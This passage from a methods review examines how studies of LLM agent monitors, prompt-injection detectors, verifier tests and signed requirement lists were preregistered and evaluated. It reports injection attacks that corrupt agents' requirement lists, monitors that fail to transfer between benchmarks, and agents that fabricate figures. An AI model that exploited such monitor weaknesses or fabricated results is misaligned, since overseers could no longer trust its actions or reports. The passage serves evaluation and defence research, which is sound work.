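The researchers counted a reversal only if the detector that scored lower on new tools had a significant lead when the domain's tools were known. Otherwise, it might have been worse all along. By this rule, tool names caused a reversal in three domains. The sequence detector fell from above the tool-name detector to below it in four domains, but the researchers call this finding exploratory because their plan hadn't anticipated it. A similar test on recorded runs from AgentDojo didn't consistently reproduce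 the reversal caused by tool names.

Performance fell even further on a different benchmark. Five detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than chance. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 1.00 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo does contain patterns they can learn.

Testing a detector on held-out runs from the same source as its training data can give a misleadingly high score. A classifier that reads the full text of each run scored 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. In both benchmarks, specific wording largely distinguishes the harmless runs from the others. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs and 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of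 five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones. Several prompt-injection detectors also performed poorly outside their own benchmark.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, transferred much better. It prompts a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it was not trained on either benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the language model. This score may be somewhat inflated, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

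The researchers wrote four internal plans for the trained detectors and registered none of them externally. They finished the plan for the second benchmark after they knew how the detectors had transferred, and wrote another after an independent reviewer had already seen exploratory versions of most of the analyses. They describe most of the results as confirmatory re-runs of analyses whose outcome they roughly knew, rather than prospective tests.

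Only the plan for AlignmentCheck came entirely before its data. The researchers recorded a hash of the plan before they ran the monitor, and some of their predictions failed. They predicted that the monitor's precision would be clearly below 50% on both benchmarks at a 2% attack rate. This held with Llama, at 9.6% and 7.3%. It failed with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, because the estimate for AgentDojo was 32% with an interval from 20% to 59%, which includes 50%. They also expected that hiding the tool names would change the AUROC by less than 0.05, but it fell by 0.09.

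One registered prediction was that the monitor would flag fewer unsuccessful attacks than the text classifier trained on AgentDrift. This could not have come true, because the classifier flagged no AgentDojo runs. The researchers noticed this and registered a different comparison before analysing the monitor's results.

### Counting faults instead of runs

A software test suite is also a kind of detector, because it should fail when the program is wrong. Coding agents often write both the program and its tests and may then declare their own work ready for release. Sion and April (2026) asked in *Who Verifies the Builder?* whether independent tests would catch more faults.

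Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from written specifications: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. The builder also wrote its own tests. A verifier running on the same model, but without access to the builder's conversation, wrote tests first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. A second verifier, GPT-5.5, did the same. They ran each set of tests on 46 programs, each correct except for one planted fault, and repeated the whole process five times.

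Before the main runs, the study registered its models, settings, budgets, the hashes of all frozen files, and two hypotheses. The first was that the Claude verifier would catch more faults than the builder's own tests. The second was that the two verifiers would differ, in either direction.

Five repetitions of 46 faults give 230 results for each set of tests, but Sion and April treated each fault as one unit. For each fault, they calculated how often each set of tests caught it over the five repetitions. They then counted how many faults favoured each side and applied a sign test, ignoring ties. In the first comparison, 12 faults weren't tied, and they split 11 to 1:

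$$p=2\times\frac{1+12}{2^{12}}\approx0.006.$$

| Comparison | Faults favouring the Claude verifier | Faults favouring the other side | Ties | p with Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude verifier against the builder's tests | 11 | 1 | 34 | 0.006 |
| Claude verifier against GPT-5.5 | 13 | 0 | 33 | 0.0005 |

Both hypotheses held. The Claude verifier caught 95% of the faults on average, compared with 85% for the builder's own tests. GPT-5.5 also caught 85%, so using a model from another company brought no improvement in this study. With only one model from each company, the result can't show whether different training matters or whether GPT-5.5 wrote weaker tests here.

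The evidence for the first hypothesis is narrower than the total of 46 faults suggests. Seven of the 11 favourable faults come from the booking service and none from the loans service, where the builder and the Claude verifier caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time. Treating each service as one unit would leave two wins and a tie, far too little data for a significant result. Sion and April had also revised the documents service after a pilot. But other language models wrote the booking and loans services, and on those two alone the split was 7 to 0 in favour of the hypothesis (p = 0.016).

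After the runs, Sion and April found a defect in the software that ran the tests. The software couldn't run parametrised tests, which repeat one check with several inputs, and counted them as failures even on correct programs. Of the 323 verifier tests that they had classed as invalid, 282 were invalid because of this defect. Nobody noticed the defect until the builder objected that it had received complaints based on tests that couldn't run.

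The defect did little harm to the two main results, because the analysis excluded any test that failed on a correct program. If anything, the defect made the verifiers look worse. Sion and April kept the registered results and added an exploratory rescoring with working tests, which gave 11 to 0 for the first comparison and 10 to 0 for the second.

The defect hurt another measure much more. If any failed test were enough to block a release, the Claude verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases with the defect and in eight without it. The registration couldn't prevent the defect, but it made clear which result the researchers had promised to report.

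The study also leaves open whether the tests would catch the builder's own mistakes, because every program the builder finished was correct.

### An assumption that five seeds could not test

Using a judge model to check every step of a run can cost more than the run itself. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) studies cheaper monitors that learn from healthy runs and score a step in about 200 microseconds. The study includes 2,823 agent runs and a simulation that generates the monitor's input directly, without an agent.

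In the simulation, the monitor calls the judge only when a run looks suspicious. Dubey repeated the simulation with five random seeds, which change the simulated runs. A hypothesis about the monitor alone and another about the monitor and judge together each held for four of the five seeds. Together, the monitor and judge caught 82% as many failures as judging every step would, with 8% of the judge calls.

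The second result depended on the assumption that the judge would catch 90% of failures and raise a false alarm 2% of the time. Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It caught 55% of the failures and raised a false alarm 5% of the time. When the simulation used these rates, the hypothesis failed for all five seeds. The combined system still made fewer calls than judging every step, but it caught only 43% as many failures.

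Repeated checking probably explains why a weaker judge hurts the combined system so much. If its misses are independent, a judge that catches 90% of failures in one check catches 99.9% in three, so one check catches 90% as many failures as three. A judge that catches 55% in one check catches 91% in three, so one check catches only 60% as many.

The five seeds varied only the simulated runs. Every repetition used the same assumed judge, so success on four of the five seeds was weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed. Researchers planning a simulation should list its assumptions and specify which ones they will measure before relying on the result.

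Preregistration did prevent a weak claim in another part of the study. Dubey wanted to know whether the monitors could detect fabricated figures in ordinary runs, and committed in advance to making no claim from fewer than 10 cases. The 55 new runs produced only two. A monitor that caught both would have had 100% recall, but with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 100%. The monitor also flagged 36% of healthy runs.

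The minimum of 10 was sensible, but the planned sample was too small to reach it. An earlier set of 30 runs had contained three fabrications. At that rate, 55 runs would produce only about five or six.

Dubey also wrote simple checks that need no statistical model. One recomputes a total from the tool results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Dubey wrote these checks after reading failed runs, then froze them and collected 120 runs of new tasks.

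| | Runs used to write the checks | 120 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 96% | 93% |
| Healthy runs flagged | 0 of 63 | 0 of 64 |

This is a proper held-out test, and the drop of three points is small enough to be due to chance. The new tasks are of the same type as the old ones, so the test can't show whether the checks would work on other types. Zero false positives in 64 runs is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of almost 5%. If 2% of runs failed, a false-positive rate of 4.7% would mean a precision of only 29%.

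The study also tested five ways of repairing a failed run. Each returned the agent to an earlier step with different instructions, and Dubey compared it with simply retrying from the same step, which fixed 16% of the failures. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45% (p = 0.0005). Two other methods had p-values of 0.019 and 0.035, which would be significant on their own but not after Bonferroni's correction for five tests. They are not significant under Holm's correction either, since 0.019 is above its second threshold of 0.0125.

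### Re-checking a revised detector on the same runs

When a calculator returns 5 for 2 × 3, an agent may silently carry on with 6. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) used such events in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* to test whether automatic labels describe agent runs correctly. Their agents solved school maths problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. The study covered eight models, with up to 1,000 runs each.

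One detector searches later steps for the wrong value or the right one to decide whether the agent used the error. Another counts a result as verified only if the agent repeated an earlier calculation. In the example of 2 × 3, the first detector would correctly report that the agent had recovered from the error. The second would report no verification, because the agent didn't use the calculator again.

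One researcher read and labelled 90 of the 180 pilot runs and compared the labels with the detectors' results. This exposed gaps in the error-use detector, for example when a model restated the correct value in words. The team revised that detector and compared it with the same human labels again, but did not change the verification detector.

| Label | Agreement before the revision | Agreement after the revision |
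|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the error | 14 of 14 | 19 of 19 |
| Error mattered for the answer | 14 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Verified the result | 67 of 81 | 67 of 81 (unchanged) |

The revised detector matched all 18 labels, so the revision fixed the four known misses and kept the other 14 correct. Software developers call this kind of check a regression test, and it is worth running. It doesn't measure how often the revised detector would be right on new runs, because a rule that listed the four missed runs as exceptions would also score 18 of 18. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge this and call the agreement an upper bound.

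The first row also shows that a perfect score can hide a weakness. The number of runs that could be compared rose from 14 to 19, presumably because the old detector had reached no verdict on the other five. Across all the pilot runs, the revision reduced undecided errors for one model from 56 to 6 of 155. The agents' behaviour had not changed, so a published rate means little unless the detector's version is reported with it.

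Agreement may be too high for other reasons as well. The reviewer could see the automatic labels, and for 67 of the 90 runs confirmed them all in a single step. But the reviewer chose the runs partly because the detectors had flagged them, which may have made the sample harder than average and lowered agreement, so the direction of the total bias isn't clear.

Agreement of 67 out of 81, or 83%, sounds good for the verification detector too. But the reviewer found real verification in only six of the 81 runs, so a detector that always said "no" would have agreed on 75 of them, or 93%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Given how often the detector and the reviewer each said "yes", chance alone would give 75.8% agreement, so

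$$\kappa=\frac{0.827-0.758}{1-0.758}\approx0.29,$$

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 14 disagreements, 12 were cases in which the detector gave credit for verification that the reviewer didn't see, often because a confused model had repeated the same calculation.

Two more people labelled 40 randomly chosen pilot runs without seeing any other labels. The verification detector's kappa was 0.28 with one of them and −0.18 with the other. The two also agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.29). People don't agree on what counts as verification, so the researchers would need a clearer definition before they could test even a better detector.

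The team could easily have tested the revised detector fairly. It could have split the pilot runs by maths problem before the first review, used one half to find gaps in the detector, and had someone label the other half blind after freezing the revision. The much larger main study can't provide that test because its runs have only automatic labels.

### The studies compared

The table shows how many cases determined each study's main result, along with what each team fixed in advance.

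| Study | Fixed before the relevant results | Correction | Cases behind the main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | Three tests and the rule for scoring runs, by their own account | Holm, over three tests | 64 successes among 660 runs | No planned test against the best simple baseline |
| *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* | Detector thresholds; a full plan only for the released monitor | Holm, for example over five domains | 1,656 runs on AgentDrift; 392 harmless runs on AgentDojo | Most plans followed the results |
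| Sion and April | Protocol, file hashes and two hypotheses | Holm, over two tests | 12 and 13 untied faults out of 46 | Software that couldn't run some tests |
| Dubey | Plan for the fabrication study; checks for the 120 new runs | Bonferroni, over five repair methods | Two fabrications in 55 runs; 120 new runs for the checks | An unmeasured judge in the simulation |
| Adeniji and colleagues | The verification detector, which they didn't revise | None for the human review | 18 to 81 reviewed runs per label | Revised detector re-checked on the same runs |

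A rehearsal on pilot data could have exposed several of these problems before the main runs. One parametrised test on a correct program would have revealed Sion and April's software defect, and trying the text classifier on a few AgentDojo runs would have shown that the monitor could not flag fewer runs than the classifier did. Dubey needed only 161 prompts to find that the assumed judge was too accurate. A team can rehearse this way without opening its held-out cases, and should do so before freezing its plan.

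## What audits show about preregistration in practice

Readers could find the weak points of the five detector studies because the researchers described in detail what they ran and when. Papers that introduce agent benchmarks often omit much simpler facts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for apparently the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. The reports used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

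### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers. Eight introduce agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena, and four introduce older sets of questions or short programming problems that need no agent. They scored each paper together with its code repository in five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

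| Field | What full disclosure includes | Mean, eight agent papers | Mean, four older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of cases, scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule, hash of the software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
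| Failure breakdown | Counts of named kinds of failure, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers reports what its runs cost, and none identifies its software environment by a hash. Several give a tag instead, a label that the maintainers can later attach to different software.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, leaving out the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older papers, lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although they suggest that the field pulls that average down. The cost field matters more, and its scoring looks uneven. MBPP, one of the older sets, got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training. SWE-bench got zero, although the paper reports training a model for 20 hours on four processors. Without the cost and harness fields, the agent papers average 0.48 and the older ones 0.71. Agent papers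 still disclose less, mainly about the benchmark's exact version and the kinds of failure.

A single auditor scored each paper once, and some scores are hard to reconcile. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state their sampling method, use one attempt per task, and don't name the software that ran the open models, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Three half-point changes in the same direction would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the uncertainty affects individual papers more than the comparison between groups. Twelve papers are also too few to describe the field, and later studies that use these benchmarks may disclose more than the papers that introduced them.

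The audit measures whether a reader could try to repeat a run. It has no field for whether the researchers had a plan or how many prompts they tried, so a team that reported the best of fifty prompts could get a full score. Still, readers need this kind of disclosure to check whether researchers followed a plan. If the plan specifies one attempt per task, for example, readers can't check that unless the paper reports the number of attempts.

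### Who controls the date

Some researchers describe their recent studies of language models and agents as preregistered, but they use the word for very different records. The table orders these records by how hard it would be for the researchers to fake the date.

| Record | Who sets the date | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in a private repository | The researchers | Nothing until they open the repository |
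| Commit in a public repository | The researchers, though others may hold dated copies | The plan's text and the order of changes |
| Entry in a public registry | The registry | The plan's text, its date and any updates |
| Independent timestamp | An outside authority | That the plan existed by that date, once the researchers release it |

A commit is a saved version of a project in Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes. Each commit contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old version changes every later hash. But the date comes from the computer that makes the commit, and its owner can set the clock. A team could also rebuild the whole history with new dates before showing it to anyone.

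Li saved the plan for the study of frozen judges in a private repository on 23 September 2026, before sending the judges any of the main requests. Li calls the study "preregistered" but explains that this record is neither public nor independently dated. The study's log shows that Li first wrongly claimed public preregistration and corrected the claim two days after freezing the plan.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tests how well language models keep a simple ledger over 400 steps. The paper lists hashes for nine plans, including one for an experiment that never ran, and two amendments. According to the repository, Serval saved one plan at 22:41 and collected the first data for it at 23:58. Serval acknowledges that those times come from the author's own machine.

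For the first experiment, Serval chose the final test after looking at three of the 20 repetitions, and made the formal hash only after reading the results. The paper therefore doesn't call the test preregistered, but reports that the effect also appears in the other 17 repetitions and on a second machine. This is more useful to readers than a hash would have been, because Serval didn't use those runs to choose the test.

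The Open Science Framework (OSF) is a public registry that dates each plan and keeps a fixed copy. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) used it to register three of four studies in which groups of ten agents faced social pressure and some of them had safety instructions. Fukui registered the second study between its exploratory and confirmatory stages. This design is sensible if the paper reports the confirmatory stage separately, since a pooled result would include the data that suggested the hypotheses.

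The abstract of Fukui's paper calls all four studies preregistered, but the methods section states that the first was exploratory. That first study produced the paper's most striking claim, that safety instructions made groups of agents behave worse in Japanese (p = 0.038). Fukui had not predicted this, and the registered fourth study found that the effect depended on the model. Someone who read only the abstract would think the result confirmed a prediction. They could easily catch the mistake by checking the public registry, which has no entry for the first study.

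### How hashes and timestamps work

Most of these researchers computed their hashes with SHA-256, a standard method that turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. It cuts the file into blocks and mixes each block into a running value, so every part of the file affects the hash. To cheat, a researcher would need to find two different plans with the same hash, then reveal whichever fitted the results. Finding such a pair would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

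A team can publish the hash and keep the plan private, as long as the plan isn't easy to guess. If a rival expects the file to contain either "A beats B" or "B beats A", the rival can hash both sentences and see which one matches. Adding a line of random characters to the file prevents this.

A hash contains no date. An internet standard called RFC 3161 adds one in four steps:

1. The researcher's software computes the plan's hash and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority.
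2. The authority adds the time from its own clock and signs the hash and the time together with a private key.
3. The researcher keeps the signed result with the plan.
4. Later, anyone can hash the plan again, compare the two hashes and check the signature with the authority's public key.

An authority's signed timestamp shows that the plan existed by the stated time, provided that the authority's clock was right and nobody had stolen its key. The OpenTimestamps service avoids relying on one authority. It combines many users' hashes into one and records that hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, which thousands of computers store.

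Readers also need to know that the data came later, which a timestamp on the plan doesn't show. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, solved part of this problem. The study, which didn't involve agents, tested whether two language models would turn a theory into more similar programs if they received it as explicit instructions rather than as prose. Sixteen random bits from a public service run by NIST, the US standards institute, determined how the formats were assigned. The service had not yet produced the bits when Panossian timestamped the plan, so nobody could have known the assignment at that point.

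Even this can't rule out a rehearsal, because a researcher could run everything in both formats before writing and timestamping the plan. A timestamp also can't show that there was only one plan. A registry that makes every entry public would let readers see the failed plans too, so it protects better against hidden plans than a timestamp does, even though a timestamp can be harder to fake.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, found a similar limit with agents. In their system, one agent turns a user's request into a list of requirements, software signs the list, and other agents act on it. When an attacker altered the list in transit, Qwen3-8B violated a requirement in 79% of runs with unsigned lists and in none with signed lists, because the system refused to act on an altered list. But when the attacker added a line to the request before the signing, violations with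 signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5%. Each of those violations came from a corrupted list with a valid signature. Similarly, a hash protects whatever plan the researchers wrote, including one they wrote after seeing the results.

Software can make researchers fix their rules before they see the evidence, if someone else runs it. In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) built such a program for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. It stores a hash of the rules before giving the agent access to the evidence, so the agent can't rewrite the rules after a failed check. A group that holds sealed cases for other researchers could use the same kind of program.

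### Predictions that failed

Panossian reported both hypotheses as "not supported". The plan set 27 criteria for each hypothesis in each of two analyses, and only 19 of the 108 checks passed. One comparison was significant after a Bonferroni correction, and without a plan it could easily have been reported as the main finding. In the other planned analysis, the same effect was about a tenth of the size and fell below the required minimum.

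The rule required passing all 108 checks, which is so strict that failing it is weak evidence against a real effect. If a real effect had a 95% chance of passing each check independently, it would pass all of them only 0.4% of the time. The checks overlap, so the actual chance would be higher, but many real effects would still fail. The measurements are better evidence. One of the two main measures came out between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance and well below the 0.80 the plan required.

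Other studies had mixed results. Li predicted from data on web agents that judges would accept a failed patch more often when other agents had solved the same task. Instead, judges accepted failed patches 38 to 48 percentage points less often on tasks that all the other agents had solved than on tasks that none had solved. Serval predicted that two larger models would make no counting errors, but the largest made some in 2 of 20 repetitions.

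Failed predictions make a plan more believable, since someone writing it after seeing the results would have little reason to include them. But they don't show how many failed studies stay unpublished. Estimating that would require following up every plan in a registry and counting those that never led to a paper.

A plan can also commit researchers to a bad test. Serval had planned to conclude that a reminder repaired the model's memory if errors did not rise significantly during the run. A smaller experiment would have met this criterion more easily, because it would have had less power to detect a rise. One of Li's rules had a similar flaw, because a judge that treated all agents alike could have met it. Li noticed this before reading most of the data, kept the registered result and added a comparison with simulated judges of that kind. Reporting both analyses is the best solution, because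 readers can see the promised one as well as the better one.

### Which deviations matter

Chen and colleagues froze their first plan before any model had produced output. They numbered their amendments from v1.1 to v1.11 and recorded what they knew when they wrote each one. The table lists the most important amendments.

| Amendment | Change | What the team had already seen |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1, v1.2 | Simpler launch rules; second model, Llama-3.1-8B, postponed | No model output |
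| v1.3 | Fix to the experimental setup | A failed pilot |
| v1.5 | gpt-oss-20b replaces Llama | Results for Qwen3-8B, but no output from either of these two models |
| v1.9 | A third model, gemma-4-12b, added | Results for Qwen3-8B, but no output from gemma on the study's tasks |
| v1.11 | A filter that blocks corrupted lists before signing | Results of the attack that the filter is meant to stop |

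Chen and colleagues froze each amendment "before the runs or the analysis it governs", which allowed some amendments to come after the runs. They chose gpt-oss-20b before its results existed, but when they designed the filter, they already had the attacked runs and knew how the attacks worked. The filter blocked every violation that the attacks had caused, but its word lists came partly from the attack texts, so Chen and colleagues rightly describe this result as a best case.

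Three questions separate these situations:

1. When the researchers made the change, had they seen any results that it could affect?
2. If so, could they tell which option would give the result they wanted?
3. Does the paper also report the result under the original plan?

If either of the first two answers is no, the planned test is still confirmatory. If both are yes, the researchers could again choose their result, so the new analysis is exploratory. Reporting the original result as well lets readers see how much the change affected the outcome.

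| Change | Had they seen relevant results? | Could they tell which option was better? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panossian restarted three runs that had stopped before reading any data | No | No | Harmless |
| Li continued with three judges when the fourth stopped responding | Only on another benchmark | Hardly | Test still confirmatory, but for three judges |
| Chen and colleagues replaced Llama | Only for another model | Partly | Test still confirmatory, but for a different model |
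| Chen and colleagues added the filter | Yes | Yes | Exploratory |
| Serval replaced the scoring program | Yes | Yes | Exploratory |

Li lost the fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, after 7,653 of 8,750 planned verdicts and before reading any judge's verdicts on the coding tasks. Choosing a substitute after reading them would have been much more questionable. The paper reports Claude's partial results separately.

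The replacement of Llama is less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues dropped it because it had been unstable in their other studies, so they used some knowledge of how it would behave. Its replacement, gpt-oss-20b, was also unreliable and failed to produce a usable list for 22% of tasks. The pilot for Qwen3-8B had allowed a failure rate of at most 10%, but the team ran no pilot for gpt-oss-20b. The main result probably doesn't depend on this choice, because signed lists reduced violations under attack by 60, 36 and 43 points with the three models.

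Replacing a model matters more when a study claims that its results generalize. Fukui twice updated the fourth study's registration to replace models, and concluded from the study's three models that the effect in English holds across models. With so few models, one substitution could change that conclusion, so readers need to know whether anyone had already run the original models before they were replaced.

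Deviating from a preregistered plan can be right, even if it makes the result exploratory, because following the plan may preserve a false finding. Serval's first scoring program gave each line of the model's output a single label, so a line with both a counting error and a copying or adding error was labeled only as a counting error. As a result, showing the model a list of earlier codes appeared to reduce its copying and adding errors (p = 0.0002). After an outside reviewer pointed out the problem, Serval scored each kind of error separately, and the apparent benefit disappeared (p = 0.71).

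### Deviations that nobody reports

Readers know about all these changes because the researchers logged them. Researchers who logged eleven amendments may have changed less of their plan than researchers who logged none, so a long log is no reason to trust a study less. To find unreported changes, someone has to compare the original plan with the paper.

Outsiders compared the retracted psychology paper by Protzko and colleagues with its preregistered plan. Nobody outside the team can do this while the plan is in a private repository, as Li's still was when the paper came out. Panossian makes the comparison easy by reprinting the timestamped plan in full, including three statements that had since become false.
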